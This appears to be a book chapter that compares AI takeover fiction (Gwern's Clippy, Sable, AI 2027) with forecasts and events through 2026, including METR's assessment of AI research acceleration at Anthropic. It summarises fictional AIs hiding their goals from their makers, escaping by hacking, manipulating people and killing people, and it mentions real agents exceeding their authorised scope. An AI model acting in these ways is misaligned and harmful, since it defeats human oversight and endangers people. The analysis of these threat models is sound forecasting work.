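In the 2022 story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern tried to depict a fast takeoff using only known kinds of machine learning, and linked to the research. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an automated search for better neural networks, keeping it just small enough to avoid an international reporting rule, and goes out to the bars. By three in the morning, partly through luck, the search has produced a network called HQU that understands it is a program being trained for reward.

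HQU has read an old web page about Clippy, an imaginary AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. It predicts text partly by working out who is speaking, so it considers whether it might be Clippy itself. It puts the chance at about 0.001%, but permanent control of its own reward would be worth so much that even this changes what it does. It breaks into a badly made website and copies itself out. (Tice and colleagues later tested a milder version of this idea, that models may imitate the AIs they read about.)

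On Friday the escaped program finds a flaw in a cryptocurrency, and by Sunday it is spending $50 million an hour on rented computers. It then finds a flaw in Linux that gives it about a billion devices. After that, people have no realistic way to delete every copy. A far more capable successor is running by the following Friday, and within a month it controls the Earth and is thinking about the stars.

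Another AI, LevAIthan, notices in time. A national laboratory owns this much larger system, whose parts have to explain themselves in words people can check. LevAIthan raises the alarm on Monday, but the checking is slow, and the managers who read its warning lack the authority to act on it. They run LevAIthan again to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy's drones destroy it during the second run.

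In the discussion of *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a critical post on LessWrong, one participant argues that a network trained only to find security flaws would do so better than a general network of the same size. If so, defenders might well have found the Linux flaw first. Another participant agrees that it is somewhat implausible for one engineer to train Clippy in a world without such specialized networks, unless regulation in the story prevents people from training larger models. The story's reporting rule gives that reply some support, though MoogleBook's researcher avoids the rule fairly easily.

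Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares included a takeover story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic lets its new AI, Sable, work overnight on hard mathematics problems using a huge number of chips. Sable realizes that further training would change what it wants, hides this from its makers, and later gets copies of itself out of the company. It earns money, manipulates people, and releases a disease that causes cancer, so that the world gives AI more work and computing power in the hope of a cure. Sable is slow to make itself much more intelligent because a smarter successor might not share its goals, the same problem its makers had.

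Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real events to follow this plot. They compare the problem to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which you can do without predicting the path of each molecule. That is a good answer to complaints about the details, as long as the outcome is as predictable as melting. Physicists have tested their theory of melting many times, but there is no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do.

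### Chains and routes

Each of these stories is a long chain of events, so the earlier point about detailed scenarios applies to them too. Gwern's story requires at least ten things to happen for Clippy to succeed, including live internet access, two undiscovered flaws and a slow reaction at the laboratory. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all ten happening is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 60% each, it is about 0.6%.

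The usual reply is that a machine blocked on one route would try another. If there were twenty independent routes to a takeover, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Soares argued along these lines in 2022, adding that a good outcome, in which people keep control, also requires many things to go right.

But the twenty routes aren't independent, because they all need a machine that wants power, can plan in secret and gets the chance to act. If there is a 20% chance that such a machine will exist, the chance of a takeover by these routes can't exceed 20%, however many there are. Most of the disagreement is about this shared condition, and adding another route, such as a new cryptocurrency flaw, doesn't settle it.

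The events in a story can be worth preparing for even if they are improbable. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts the way defense planners treat scenarios. Planners choose plausible, serious situations and work out a response without waiting for everyone to agree on the odds.

### A story with dates

*AI 2027* (2025) is much easier to check because it moves forward a few months at a time and includes numbers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each later period in turn until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process.

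*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research. During 2027 its AIs take over programming and then research, and by the end of the year it has a superintelligence. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain sees signs that its AI has goals of its own but continues because it fears a Chinese competitor, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to designs that people can monitor more easily, and humans stay in charge. The slowdown ending was written second, to show a more hopeful outcome.

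| Story | What drives the takeoff | Elapsed time | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's Omega Team | An AI redesigns itself | A day of redesign, then a much longer campaign | One |
| Gwern's Clippy | A lucky training run, then stolen computers | About a week, and a month to the end | One, in a billion copies, and a slow rival |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | A night of thinking, then escape | A long secret campaign | One that matters |
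| *AI 2027* | AIs automate AI research | About a year to superintelligence, with the deaths in 2030 | Several, with one company ahead |

Many people took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. In November 2025, its authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. For example, if someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030 because the total doesn't pass 50% until then.

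Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, published an earlier forecast story, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of his coauthors, describes it as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Collier (2026) interviewed him about the story in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Its accuracy is impressive, but people went back to the story because it had done well, and they had no reason to reread the 2021 forecasts that failed.

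### The authors' own grades

Kokotajlo and his colleagues check whether events are roughly following *AI 2027* and, if so, how fast, then adjust their forecasts. This partly answers the objection about chains, since a story can be useful for measuring progress even if nobody expects every detail to come true.

Lifland and Kokotajlo published the first grades in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each prediction with a number, they divided the actual speed of progress by the speed in the story. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and most of the predictions without numbers were on track. The last row of the table comes from their August update.

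| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese companies' lag, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |

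The overall grade depends on how one averages the predictions. The mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the authors preferred to average by category. The grade also depends on which prediction one uses. The length of programming tasks that AIs can complete grew at 104% of the pace in a trajectory from the authors' model, but at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

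If events moved at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, takeoff would run from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029, rather than from the start to the end of 2027. The story came out in April 2025 and places takeoff 21 to 33 months later. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months.

In July 2026 the authors raised the figure to about 75%. In August, Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. It also reported some clear misses. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the authors had seen no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, though they suspect it was a poor measure.

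Other people have also checked the story. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, a LessWrong post from spring 2026, rates 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The success rate among the 44 testable predictions is 61%, or 91% if the emerging ones count as successes. FutureSearch's forecasters had studied the models behind the story and expected slower progress, but a year later FutureSearch wrote that many of the predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

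These grades mostly cover the period before takeoff, when the story largely extends existing trends. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the grades, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions*, points out that nobody can grade the claims about whether AIs share their makers' goals until something goes seriously wrong.

The August update also shows how sensitive the dates are to the starting estimate. One of its methods starts from uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The gain is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift had reached 2, that the gain doubles every five months, and that coding is fully automated at an uplift of 20. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. But a study by METR, the organization that tests AI systems, had found an uplift as low as 1.04, which Kokotajlo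 treats as roughly the lower limit. Starting from a gain of 0.04 takes 8.9 doublings and moves the date to spring 2030.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

By November, Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought that events were ahead of the story in one respect, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company with access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, which mostly assisted human researchers.

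In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi quotes the *AI 2027* team as writing that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the story. Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". Zvi put the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

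The August figure, 75% of the pace, and the November figure, five months ahead, measure different things. The first combines many measures, while the second concerns only how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project had been comparing that speedup with the story's figure of 1.9 times by the end of 2026, and its earlier grades had put it far behind. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one author said that they couldn't observe the speedup directly and had made an educated guess, and that the low grade came mostly from revising their estimate for April 2025. METR's estimate was better informed than a guess, but outsiders can't check most of it.

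METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics already doubted METR's ability to act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

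METR also listed reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The benchmarks measure tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later progress look fast. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, but the estimate could still be consistent with the company-wide figure of two. If AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the other 45% unchanged, such as waiting for experiments, the whole job takes about half as long (0.55/12 + 0.45 ≈ 0.5).

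### Benchmarks and ordinary work

The Forecasting Research Institute used METR's benchmark of task length at an 80% success rate, but the 50% rate is better known. In METR's January 2026 table, the task length at 50% rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, or about six doublings in 29 months. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and could estimate only "at least 16 hours", because it doesn't consider its current tasks reliable beyond that length. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

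An AI that completes half of the test tasks that take a person 16 hours can't necessarily do two days of somebody's job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such figures from METR with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that real research is messier than the tests, that AIs succeed only on much shorter pieces of it, and that the gap between test results and real work widened from June to October 2026. He used little or no data from Anthropic, because it hadn't published any as detailed or as good, so his evidence and METR's come largely from different companies.

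Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that most, including his own, had predicted progress that was too slow. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Naam and Todd may both be right. Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AIs would improve, but *AI 2027* may have overestimated how much of a researcher's real work AIs could do by late 2026.

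### The three pathways and the record

Companies built their AI systems on purpose and trained them at great expense, and nothing in the record to November 2026 resembles a telephone network waking up. In Gwern's modern version of the awakening, HQU has its crucial insight suddenly during an otherwise ordinary run, whereas published test scores have mostly risen step by step. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, the curve looks like a continuing acceleration.

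Events have been closer to the stories about machines that redesign themselves, except that people are still involved and each round takes much longer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models that METR examined finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. That is a new model every month or two, while Prometheus goes through ten versions in a day. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings, and people supervised the work.

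Some kind of feedback loop therefore seems to exist, but one year of faster progress can't show whether it will run away. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and wasn't confident.

The stories about teaching and copying are not prominent, but they got a good deal right. Today's systems learn from a vast record of human experience, as the section on Chiang described, and a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips can support. Some of these stories also depicted uploading, but nobody has copied a human mind.

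Older fiction mostly missed the way AI reached the public. In the usual story, a secret machine reveals itself when it is too late to stop it. In reality, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots years before anyone claimed to have a superintelligence, and several companies were selling similar products and publishing their test scores. Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" comes closest, with a helpful machine in every home, but nobody in the story tests what the machines can do. *AI 2027* includes public products and competing companies, though it gives the leading company too large an advantage.

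Some secrecy remains, however. A reader of the February grades thought the public was getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies had them. By November, Anthropic had held back at least one model for three months or more, and METR needed access to such models to see how much progress had sped up. Outsiders could watch AI improve all year and still underestimate the pace, much as the human characters do in stories told from outside the laboratory.

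Some AI agents also acted outside their authorized scope in 2026, as machines in fiction often do. These incidents show that people can lose control of an AI for a while, but no AI has gained decisive power. No one knows whether a much more capable system would hide its goals as Sable does, or whether people would switch it off in time.

Part of *AI 2027* may never get a fair test. Since August, its authors have assumed in their forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, and several other companies supported him. If these companies slow down and superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027, that might not show whether *AI 2027* was wrong about how fast it could have come.
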